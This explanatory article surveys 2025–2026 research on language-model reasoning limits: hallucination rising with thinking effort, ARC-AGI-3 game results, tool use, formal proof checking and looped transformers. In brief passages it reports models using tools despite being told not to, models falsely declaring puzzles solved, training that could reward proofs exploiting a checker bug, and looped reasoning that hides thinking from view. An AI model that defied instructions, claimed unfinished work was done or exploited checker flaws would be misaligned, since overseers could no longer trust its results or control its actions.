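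More thinking often increased the share of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 9 points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. Two models made fewer errors when they thought longer, but mainly because they declined more often. xAI's Grok-3 mini declined 93% of the SimpleQA questions it no longer got wrong, and answered the other 7% correctly.

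Extra thinking can turn a guess into a confident answer. When asked about an award, gpt-oss-20b began its reasoning with "maybe in 2005" and later wrote that it was fairly sure of the year, after referring to a CV and a website it could not access. Its wrong final answers first appeared, on average, 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. Much of the later text therefore supported an answer the model had already written down.

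Zhao and colleagues argue that this limit arises because thinking only processes information already in the question or the weights. It can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a phone number the model never saw. This limit on what a model can know holds for every architecture, but it doesn't determine how much of its knowledge a model retrieves on the first try. Thinking did help somewhat on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more from high effort.

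Newer models seem to follow this pattern, at least at the highest effort settings. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 with the one-point penalty at high effort and 43 at the next setting up, and Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 66% at its second-highest setting and 67% at its highest. All of these settings allow a lot of thinking, so the comparison can't show what the first few hundred tokens add. The lowest hallucination rate on the same list, 1%, came from a model with about a billion weights and no reasoning. A low rate evidently requires neither size nor thinking, though a model can achieve one by answering very few questions.

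*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including many that have no answer or leave out information needed to answer them. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer these questions, even in mathematics and science. This is probably because reinforcement learning uses only problems that have answers, so it never rewards a model for objecting to the question. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

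*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem can't be solved, but answer anyway. Its method for getting them to decline more often partly worked. If the network already contains this information, the architecture isn't what prevents the model from saying that the problem can't be solved. Missing facts are a separate problem, and developers can address it with more training data or by letting the model look things up.

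### Games without instructions

Critics have long suspected that language models do well only on problems similar to those in their training data. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organization ARC Prize, tests this with small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, and people can solve all of them.

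Early in 2026, the highest score on these games was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, then 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that more thinking accounts for only part of this. ARC Prize ran Astra at six effort levels in two systems. In the standard system, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other system used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and to condense long conversations.

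| Thinking effort | Notes only | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With only notes, Astra generally did better the more it thought, although it did worse at low effort than with none. Once the system preserved Astra's earlier work, effort made almost no difference to the score. Most of the failures in the standard system therefore came from losing information between turns, which longer thinking only partly made up for. More thinking also lowered the total cost when the system preserved Astra's reasoning, perhaps because Astra wasted fewer moves.

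These runs were still expensive. A full run of the benchmark cost at least $17,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize's list doesn't include costs for the November results.

At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many per level on average, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. In its notes on each game, Astra used a compact shorthand to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. This counts against LeCun's objection that language models can't predict what their actions will do, because planning several moves ahead in an unfamiliar game requires such predictions. But these games are deterministic and have a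 fixed goal, while LeCun is mainly interested in the physical world, which is much less predictable. ARC Prize also warns that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Not every current model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September. The companies don't publish enough about their models to show whether size, training or design accounts for the difference. Still, it would be hard to argue now that language models as a class can't do it.

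### Two older weaknesses

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse." GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother 79% of the time, but given her name, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could name her son only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lay in how they stored facts learned in training. Learning to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" doesn't teach a model to predict "Tom Cruise" after her name. The following year, researchers at Meta reduced the problem by also training models on text in reverse order.

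Thinking can sometimes get around the reversal curse. To identify a woman's famous child, for example, a model can list famous people and recall each one's mother, but this works only if the list includes the right person. Public tests of the newest models seem to be lacking. Asking who Tom Cruise's mother's son is, using her name, would no longer be a good test, because many discussions of the reversal curse mention both names together.

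Irrelevant clauses also used to cause large errors. In October 2024, Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh added harmless details to grade school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Reasoning models from 2025 were better at ignoring irrelevant information, but it still hurt them on some tasks. Gema and colleagues found that they stayed accurate on GSM-IC, an older set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences, even when they thought for longer. On harder logic puzzles, *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that adding five useless clues lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 15% (±7). The paper attributes the whole gap between its results and those of an earlier benchmark to these clues,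 but their effect seems too small to explain it, since o3-mini solved only 42% of the affected puzzles, compared with 88% of large puzzles in the earlier benchmark.

Nobody has published a comparable test of late-2026 models with irrelevant clauses. The closest recent evidence is that GPT-5.4, as mentioned earlier, did much worse on very large logic problems when they were given in different but equivalent wording. So sensitivity to details that shouldn't matter probably hasn't disappeared, but it now shows up on much harder problems than counting kiwis.

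### Is scaling alone unlikely to be enough?

Song concludes that scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures. This cautious claim is unlikely to be wrong, since one lasting failure would confirm it. Results on whether models decline to answer support it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that using larger models helped little with this, and GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its weaker predecessor.

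The review's explanation of one group of failures, which Live Science quotes as "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking", has held up less well since the review came out in February 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 results from that autumn count against it, because the benchmark required models to plan whole games whose rules they had to discover. The AI proofs in mathematics from the same period are even harder to reconcile with an inability to think in depth.

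Song's possible remedies include robustness training and embodied interaction as well as new architectures. For distraction, guessing and failures to decline, the evidence favors training, because models with broadly similar designs differ greatly and changes in training or prompting have large effects. Most of the improvement in the games came from keeping the model's earlier reasoning available. None of these experiments trained two architectures on the same data, so they can't show that the transformer itself is responsible for any of these failures.

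## Do code execution and formal checking remove the failures?

People who want language models to have more "symbolic grounding" may mean one of three things. The model can write and run a program instead of working through the steps in words. An exact program can check what the model proposes and reject mistakes. Or the system can store facts or the current state of a task in an explicit structure, such as a table or graph, so the model doesn't have to recover them from a long text.

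The evidence is strongest for running code, because researchers have tested the same models on the same problems with and without it. The evidence for checking is also strong, but it comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where exact checkers exist. There is less evidence for explicit storage, and it concerns storing the state of a task rather than facts. In Serval's experiment, for example, a short line with the true count helped a model recover from an error in all 20 runs.

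### Rebuilding a hidden formula

*Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests whether a model's chance of taking the right next step falls as a problem gets deeper. The question comes from the Diligent Learner, a theory that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2025, in which a model searches for a solution step by step and backs up after mistakes. If each step has at least a probability γ of being good, the computation needed to solve a problem T steps deep is roughly proportional to T·log(T)/γ. The search therefore stays practical if γ holds steady as problems get deeper, but not if γ collapses.

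In the test, the model reconstructs a formula that combines a series of binary terms by XOR, so the formula outputs 1 if an odd number of the terms equal 1. Each term has its own switch and uses three of 12 data bits, and it equals 1 only if the switch is on and all three bits are 1. The model gets the first g terms, where g is the depth, and 32 example rows showing the switches, the data bits and the formula's output. It must name the three data bits in the next term.

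Suppose three terms are known and a fourth is not. In one row, the first, third and fourth terms are switched on, and all the data bits are 1 except bits 7 and 11. The first term uses bits 2, 5 and 7, so it equals 0. The third uses bits 1, 2 and 9, so it equals 1. If the row's output is 0, the fourth term must equal 1 to cancel the third, so it doesn't use bit 7 or bit 11. Other rows rule out other bits, usually until only three are left.

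The known terms alone don't help predict the next one, and without them the outputs look almost random. A model that guesses has a 1 in 220 chance of being right. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did without code, along with an estimate of how many terms they would have to evaluate by hand.

| Depth | Terms to evaluate, all rows | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
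| 15 | about 240 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | about 2,000 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | about 4,100 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Both models were nearly perfect with code. In an earlier round of the study, the researchers asked models not to use tools, but Claude Opus 4.5 often used them anyway, which inflated its score.

Koplow and colleagues also checked whether small models gained from running a program or merely from having one. Models that were given a worked program but couldn't run it scored at most 0.4%, about the same as guessing, so the program alone didn't help them. This fits the Tower of Hanoi tests, in which models could write a correct program for a puzzle they failed to solve by hand. Running a program once often wasn't enough. A thinking model with 4 billion weights did better when it could run its program, see what went wrong and revise it several times.

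At depth 31, using code raised a small model's average token use by no more than about 35%. For the models with 30 billion weights, it often lowered token use because the program replaced a long written calculation.

### Was it too much work to do by hand?

At depth 255, about half of the known terms are switched on in any row. A model working by hand has to evaluate about 128 terms in each of 32 rows and look up three bits for each term. At 10 to 20 tokens per term, the whole calculation takes 41,000 to 82,000 tokens. That's long, but Yang and colleagues let much cheaper models write up to 131,072 tokens per answer. The small models also had enough room, since the same estimate gives 5,000 to 10,000 tokens at depth 31 and their context windows held 32,768 or 81,920.

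No known theorem prevents a network from solving this problem. The result of an XOR doesn't depend on the order of the terms, so a network can evaluate them all at once and count the ones, much as in the two-cup game. The problem is in TC0, and writing out intermediate results makes it easier.

Ordinary slips could explain most of the collapse. If a model got one term in 500 wrong, and a single wrong term ruined the answer, it would succeed 62% of the time at depth 15, 2% of the time at depth 127, and almost never at depth 255. That is close to Opus 4.8's record. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fall somewhat more steeply than they would at a constant slip rate, so it may also have cut the work short on the larger problems. Koplow and colleagues don't state the two models' token budgets, so it's hard to tell whether the failures came from slips, lack of effort, or too few tokens. Choosing the three bits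 that fit the most rows might also have helped, because that strategy can tolerate a few miscalculated rows.

If slips are the main cause, better training should extend the depth that models can handle without tools, as it did for running sums. Koplow and colleagues conclude that progress depends less on scaling test-time compute than on building and using tools. Their results support this conclusion for this task, but they don't show that a transformer can't do the calculation. The study also didn't compare network designs.

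### Is there a ceiling at 20 or 30 steps?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that attention itself limits how many exact steps a model can track, and that beyond this limit the model needs a tool.

In the main test, a model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbors. Across 12 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy dropped below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by writing out their reasoning and 76% to 94% with a tool.

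The tool took the starting and target orders and returned the full list of swaps, so the model had little left to do but report them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison gives an upper limit on the benefit of delegating. Even with the answer supplied, the models failed on 6% to 24% of these puzzles because of mistakes in formatting, reading or copying. GPT-4o's accuracy with the tool fell from 94% on the shortest puzzles to 82% on the longest.

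They explain the decline without tools by an error rate that grows along the chain:

ε(d) = ε₀ + c·d

Here ε(d) is the chance of an error at step d. For GPT-4o, they estimated ε₀ at 2% and c at 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives an error rate of 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then at most about exp(−ε₀d − cd²/2), or 35% for 30 steps. GPT-4o solved 34% of puzzles at that depth. The close match is partly expected, because they fitted ε₀ and c to the same results.

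The claim of an architectural ceiling is hard to reconcile with the theorems about written steps. This puzzle can be solved simply by repeatedly swapping two neighbors that are in the wrong order relative to the target. Each swap brings the row one step closer to the target, so the solver never has to search. As in the cup game, a transformer that writes down the row after each swap can in principle continue until its context window is full.

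Guo and colleagues cite these theorems, and their own estimate supports the same conclusion. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions and a long context window, they calculate that one attention layer could carry about 18,000 bits, while storing the order of 16 items takes only 44. They therefore suggest that the model fails because attention spreads more thinly as the chain gets longer, making the current state harder to retrieve, rather than because it lacks total capacity. In open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but both also change with depth, so the correlation can't establish the cause.

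Even if Guo and colleagues are right about attention, removing old text might be enough to fix the problem. MAKER completed more than a million Tower of Hanoi moves with a small transformer that saw only the latest position and the previous move. Guo and colleagues found that cutting one model's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its horizon, but that model's answers averaged about 1,400 tokens, so the cut would rarely have removed any earlier steps.

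The most direct evidence for a ceiling comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. Accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of ten swaps or fewer, but by only 0.9 points, from 18.4% to 19.3%, on puzzles of more than 20 swaps. This is weak evidence about transformers in general, and Guo and colleagues say that larger models and datasets are needed to tell whether the model lacks capacity or training data.

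Other details also suggest that training and effort matter. The small reasoning model o3-mini had the longest horizon, ahead of the larger o3, with both running at medium effort. In a sample of failed attempts, 21% ended because the model declared success before reaching the target. GPT-5 kept a running sum correctly for 2,176 steps in Sinha and colleagues' tests, although a single total is easier to maintain than a row of 16 items. The 19-to-31-step range probably describes fairly well how these models performed under these conditions, but it shouldn't be read as a fixed limit of the architecture.

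### Pairing a generator with a checker

A program helps only if the model knows what to compute. When it doesn't, it can guess, and an exact checker can reject the wrong guesses. When Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo is used for planning, the checker simulates each action to see whether it is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal. If the plan fails either check, the checker's report goes into the next prompt.

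Kambhampati and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of Blocks World problems with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker. When they disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved only about 10%. The problems were logically the same and so was the checker, but a checker can't supply a correct plan if the model never proposes one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, divided the work differently. A deduction program uses fixed rules to derive everything it can from a geometry diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, a specially trained language model suggests an extra construction, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program runs again. On 30 olympiad problems, the deduction program alone solved 14, and the full system solved 25. Using GPT-4 to suggest constructions raised the total only to 15, so most of the gain came from the language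 model's special training.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours in total.

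A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language. This showed that mathematics at that level doesn't require a formal checker, and that longer thinking plus better training had overtaken the more symbolic systems. People still had to check the proofs by reading them, which is manageable when a proof is six pages long.

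Outside mathematics, a checker can often detect only some of the possible errors. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports. In one setup, the model retrieved some evidence and answered once. In the other, it planned its searches, and a program checked each answer's arithmetic, units and citations, then sent back any problems if the budget allowed. The program couldn't verify that the answer was correct, because a calculation can be internally sound and still use the wrong figures.

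At the largest budget, the system with the checker got about 44% of questions right, compared with 40% for the single answer. At a budget of 1,000 tokens, it got only one question right, while the single answer got 180, because planning used nearly all the tokens. Better searches and extra attempts, rather than the checking, may explain part of the advantage at larger budgets. Each answer was also limited to 256 tokens, which left the model little room to reason, so a longer chain of thought might have narrowed the gap.

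### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents had written in Lean over 11 days, largely without human help. Anthropic's report on the run gives totals of 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code.

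Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reported in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that he had compiled the code and it passed. Buzzard leads a human project to formalize a more modern proof of the same theorem. He found that the agents had followed the early literature faithfully and added no new mathematics. For small exponents, the proof relies on an earlier formalization by people. He was impressed that software could now convert thousands of pages of published argument into checked code in under two weeks.

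The run illustrates how an exact checker changes the odds of completing a long task. Even at 99.9% accuracy per lemma, a single unchecked attempt at 533,000 lemmas would almost certainly contain an error. With a checker, an agent can retry each lemma until it passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, N lemmas take N/p attempts on average, or about 533,500 here. An error then means retrying one lemma instead of losing the whole proof. This formula is close to the Diligent Learner's, and both require that p not become tiny for the hardest parts. The method also requires a correct division into parts, which the agents had to work out and revise.

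Anthropic disclosed more about the computation than companies usually do. The agents used an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion output tokens, or some 200,000 for each of the 29,511 theorems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output would cost about $240,000, and the large amount of text the agents had to read would cost extra. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his five-year grant of £1 million.

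The agents also needed somewhere to keep track of the project. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. It stores the statements in a tree linked by Lean proofs, according to the lab. Each statement also had a plain-language description so that agents could find and reuse one another's results. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. This is some of the best evidence for storing state explicitly, but it isn't a controlled comparison and it comes from people with a stake in the platform.

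The agents didn't depend on this platform for long. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced a formal proof with general tools and a shared database, so a shared record remained part of the system. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's formalization took 30 hours. The later effort used a newer model and far more agents, so we can't tell from the difference in speed what the change of tools contributed.

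Other AI results in mathematics have taken much less computation. An unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic says it used 31 million output tokens over two Claude Code sessions, about half a percent of the Fermat total. That many tokens would cost around $1,240 at Fable 5.2's price. The person who prompted the model was not a mathematician and left most of the mathematical choices to it. A new idea can evidently take less computation than a complete formal proof of a known result, because most of the Fermat run went into writing out steps that mathematicians usually skip.

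These runs combined long thinking, many attempts, tools and, in the Fermat case, a checker. Nobody has published a Fermat run with the same agents but without Lean, so we can't say how many errors they would have made. That comparison would be expensive, and someone would have to read the result to find the errors.

### Does adding tools change the architecture?

Giving a model a code interpreter doesn't change its architecture in the sense that matters for this debate, which is the design of the network. The model has the same layers and the same attention as before. It writes the program as tokens and reads the output as tokens, just as it reads its own chain of thought. Developers may train the model to use tools better, which changes its weights but not its design.

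The system as a whole does gain a part that executes millions of steps without slips and can store exact values outside the context window. Marcus would call this neurosymbolic, and Koplow and colleagues write of "architectures that can build and use tools". If this counts as a new architecture, almost every coding agent on the market already has one, and the claim that AI needs a new architecture would not support replacing the transformer.

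Tools succeed at depth 255, which counts against the view that longer thinking is enough by itself. Even if later models learn to do the calculation without tools, a short program will still do it with much less computation.

### What a checker can't check

Before a program can solve or check a problem, someone has to state it formally, and the tools that accept more kinds of statements are harder to use. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* compares two extremes, SMT solvers and interactive proof tools such as Lean. An SMT solver automatically decides whether a set of logical conditions can be met. It accepts only a simple logical language, but it is predictable enough for Amazon to run a billion times a day in its security controls for cloud storage. Interactive proof tools can express nearly all of mathematics, but they are notoriously difficult even for experts. Agents that write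 Lean may remove much of this difficulty.

Code execution and formal checking can't remove the problem of choosing the right thing to check. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list, but its formal specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. To rule that program out, someone has to notice that the output must also contain the same items as the input. A payroll system or a medical device can have very many such requirements, and some may not occur to anyone until the program is in use.

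Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favorable case for formal checking because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents had proved the theorem as already stated in Lean's mathematics library. If the agents had defined an advanced concept oddly in the proof, the theorem would still hold, since its statement doesn't mention that concept. When a theorem is about advanced concepts, an expert also has to read their definitions. Much of the work on which models did poorly in Epoch's tests has no useful formal statement, and a proof checker can't confirm that a graphic is easy to read or that a research plan is worth carrying out.

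The checker is also software and can have bugs. Days after the Fermat announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a flaw in Lean made it accept a short, bogus proof of the theorem. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next release candidate. A 13-million-line proof that follows the published argument is unlikely to depend on such a flaw. The risk is greater when developers use a checker to reward a model during training, because reinforcement learning trains the model to produce whatever passes, including proofs that exploit a bug.

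## Does repeating layers work better than writing more tokens?

Unlike tools, looped models change the design of the language model. They run the same layers several times for each token, which directly addresses the limit on what a transformer can do in one pass. Google researchers proposed the idea in 2018, but looped language models with billions of weights only appeared in 2025.

### How a loop works

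A looped transformer with 24 layers can feed the vectors from layer 24 back into layer 1 several times before it chooses a token. Running the 24 layers four times gives as many sequential steps as GPT-3's 96 layers, but the computer has to store only 24 layers of weights. Looping doesn't save computation, because each pass takes about as much as the first.

In another form of latent reasoning, the model still runs through its layers once per position, but it uses the top layer's vector as the next input instead of choosing a word. Each vector takes up a new position, as a written word would, whereas a loop reworks existing positions.

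### Which problems need fewer rounds?

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a problem as a diagram of small operations, some of which need the results of others. A chain of thought writes down one result at a time, so its length grows with the total number of operations. A loop can carry out every operation whose inputs are ready at once, so the number of loops depends only on the longest sequence in which each operation needs the previous one's result. For 1,000 swaps in the cup game, a looped model that combines the swaps in pairs needs about ten loops, while a chain of thought needs about 1,000 tokens.

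Small trained transformers behaved much as this predicts. On a version of the game with 64 rearrangements, a looped model scored 0.8% with four loops, about the same as guessing among 120 orders, and 100% with six. Combining 64 items in pairs also takes six rounds. A chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 tokens and 100% with 32. On the task of deciding whether one point in a network could be reached from another, six loops gave 99% accuracy and a chain of 32 tokens gave 88%.

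Looping reduces the number of rounds but not the total computation. Six loops over 64 positions update 384 vectors, whereas reading the 64 inputs once and writing 32 tokens updates 96. Xu and Sato argue that the user's wait is still similar, because chips process many positions at once more efficiently than one token at a time. Their theorem also allows the looped network to get larger as the problem grows, which a chain of thought doesn't require.

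Some calculations can't be split up like this because each step needs the result of the last. For these, looping replaces written steps with internal ones but doesn't reduce the total work. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that a model with L loops per token can, within certain limits, simulate a Turing machine with a written chain that is shorter by a factor of L, but the number of runs through the block stays the same. For example, ten loops per token could shorten a chain of 10,000 tokens to 1,000, but the model would still run the block 10,000 times.

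### What a written chain keeps

Models choose tokens partly at random, and some calculations benefit from this randomness. For example, to estimate how many settings of 50 switches meet at least one of a list of conditions, you can test a well-chosen random sample instead of all 2^50 settings. A model that writes tokens can generate such a sample, while a model that only repeats its layers computes the same vectors from the same input every time.

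Xu and Sato prove that chain of thought can approximate some quantities that no looped model can, if there are counting problems that can be approximated quickly only with randomness. This assumption is questionable, since most complexity theorists expect that randomness can eventually be removed from efficient algorithms. Adding random noise to a looped model is also easy, and *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) describes several recent designs that do so.

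The more lasting advantage of writing tokens is probably memory. Each token in a chain of thought adds a position where the model can store results, whereas running a loop for longer adds no new vectors. Theorists sometimes give a looped model extra room by adding blank tokens to its input, but they have to decide in advance how much room it will need. Looped language models avoid this problem because they also write text.

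### The first latent language models

In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2, a small model, to reason with vectors instead of written steps, a method they called Coconut. It scored 97.0% on a logic task that required choosing among branching paths, compared with 77.5% for written steps, but on grade school math it scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9%. A control model that went through the same gradual training but had no vectors to reason with scored 95.5% on the logic task, so most of the gain there came from the training.

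In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a larger looped model with 3.5 billion weights and trained it on 800 billion tokens of text. During training, it ran its middle layers a random number of times, 32 on average. Partway through training, it solved about 10% of grade school math problems, compared with 2% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The finished model performed roughly as well as OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024 with twice as many weights. It could use as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights, which some reports, such as 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), mistake for scoring as well as a model of that size.

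The Ouro models, from October 2025, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and run all their layers four times. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Their developers reported that the models matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. For example, the larger Ouro model scored 91% on a set of 500 competition problems, while the base version of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 62%.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that this kind of comparison favours looped models. Running a model four times per token during training takes about four times as much computation, so the larger Ouro should be compared with a model of around 10.4 billion weights. Ouro therefore performed about as well for its training computation as the models with 12 billion weights. The models also learned from different data, which may explain some of the difference.

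### Comparisons on the same data

*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov et al., 2026) compares a looped model with two ordinary ones, all trained on the same 310 billion tokens. One ordinary model had 1.4 billion weights, as many as the looped model. The other had 3.9 billion, so it used about as much computation per answer as the looped model did with three loops. The table shows the scores as percentages.

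| Test | Ordinary, 1.4B | One loop | Two loops | Three loops | Four loops | Ordinary, 3.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school math (GSM8K) | 69.1 | 60.7 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 54.1 | 44.2 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| Reading (DROP) | 38.6 | 22.2 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 46.5 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 57.3 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

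For a given number of stored weights, looping helped a lot. For a given amount of computation per answer, the ordinary 3.9-billion-weight model was slightly better than the looped one at math and reading and clearly better at common sense. Training the looped model also took 1.4 times as much computation. Most of the gain from looping came by the third loop, and in a trial with eight loops, the last four added almost nothing.

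Other controlled tests had similar results. In *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), a looped model predicted text slightly better than its ordinary counterpart when both trained on the same number of tokens, but worse when both used the same amount of training computation. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) found that small looped models fell behind ordinary ones with nearly twice as many weights when both trained for much longer than usual, although a modified looped design kept up.

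Gao and colleagues say they have overcome this disadvantage. Their largest model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights, uses 2 billion of them per token, and runs each layer twice before going on to the next. They report that it did substantially better than an ordinary 30-billion-weight model. But they matched the two models by training time, not by number of operations. Loopie did about 42% more computation per token in its main layers, and made up the time because it needed less memory, which let the chips work more efficiently. Better results for the same training time would matter to a company that pays for chips by the hour, but they don't show that looping makes better use of each operation.

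Bai (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, also reports that a looped design beat the ordinary OLMo3 design at three sizes after 400 billion tokens of training. At the largest size, 3 billion weights, the looped design scored 2.1 percentage points higher over ten tasks. The models trained on the same amount of text but may not have used the same amount of computation.

More loops can also make a model much worse. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained programming models with 7 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens each. Running the layers twice raised the share of software repairs completed on SWE-bench Verified from 43.0% to 64.4%, but running them three times lowered it to 27.6%. A shortcut that speeds up the loops probably contributes to this drop. From the second loop on, each token receives the previous loop's result from the token to its left instead of its own.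 The resulting mismatch stays about the same size with each loop, while the benefit of another loop shrinks.

### The largest looped models

The largest looped model with a published size seems to be a 40-billion-weight version of a programming model, listed in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026). A more informative example is Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion weights and runs its middle layers three times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model solved 48.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, more than any other open model with under 100 billion weights.

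The company also released a research version in which the number of loops can vary. Without a chain of thought, its time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one run through the looped layers to 37 seconds with three. Its scores on a test of sequential reasoning kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. Its scores on factual questions didn't rise, which fits the earlier finding that thinking can't supply missing facts. When it wrote a chain of thought, the chain got shorter with more loops.

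So loops replace some writing, but 37 seconds is far less than the hours that agents reach when they can write and use tools. Those agents are much larger models and were tested on different tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, none of the looped language models described here comes close to replacing a chain of tens of thousands of tokens.

GPT-6 Astra may be a much larger example. Shortly before its release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model but made less of its thinking visible. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping, and reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki said OpenAI's most advanced models were no more than about twice as deep as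 GPT-4. A week later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the details of the design as rumor.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra uses about as much looping as the open models that benefit from two or three loops, which is far less than hours of silent thought would require. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of Astra with and without looping, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed to the model's jump on ARC-AGI-3.

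### Tiny models that solve puzzles

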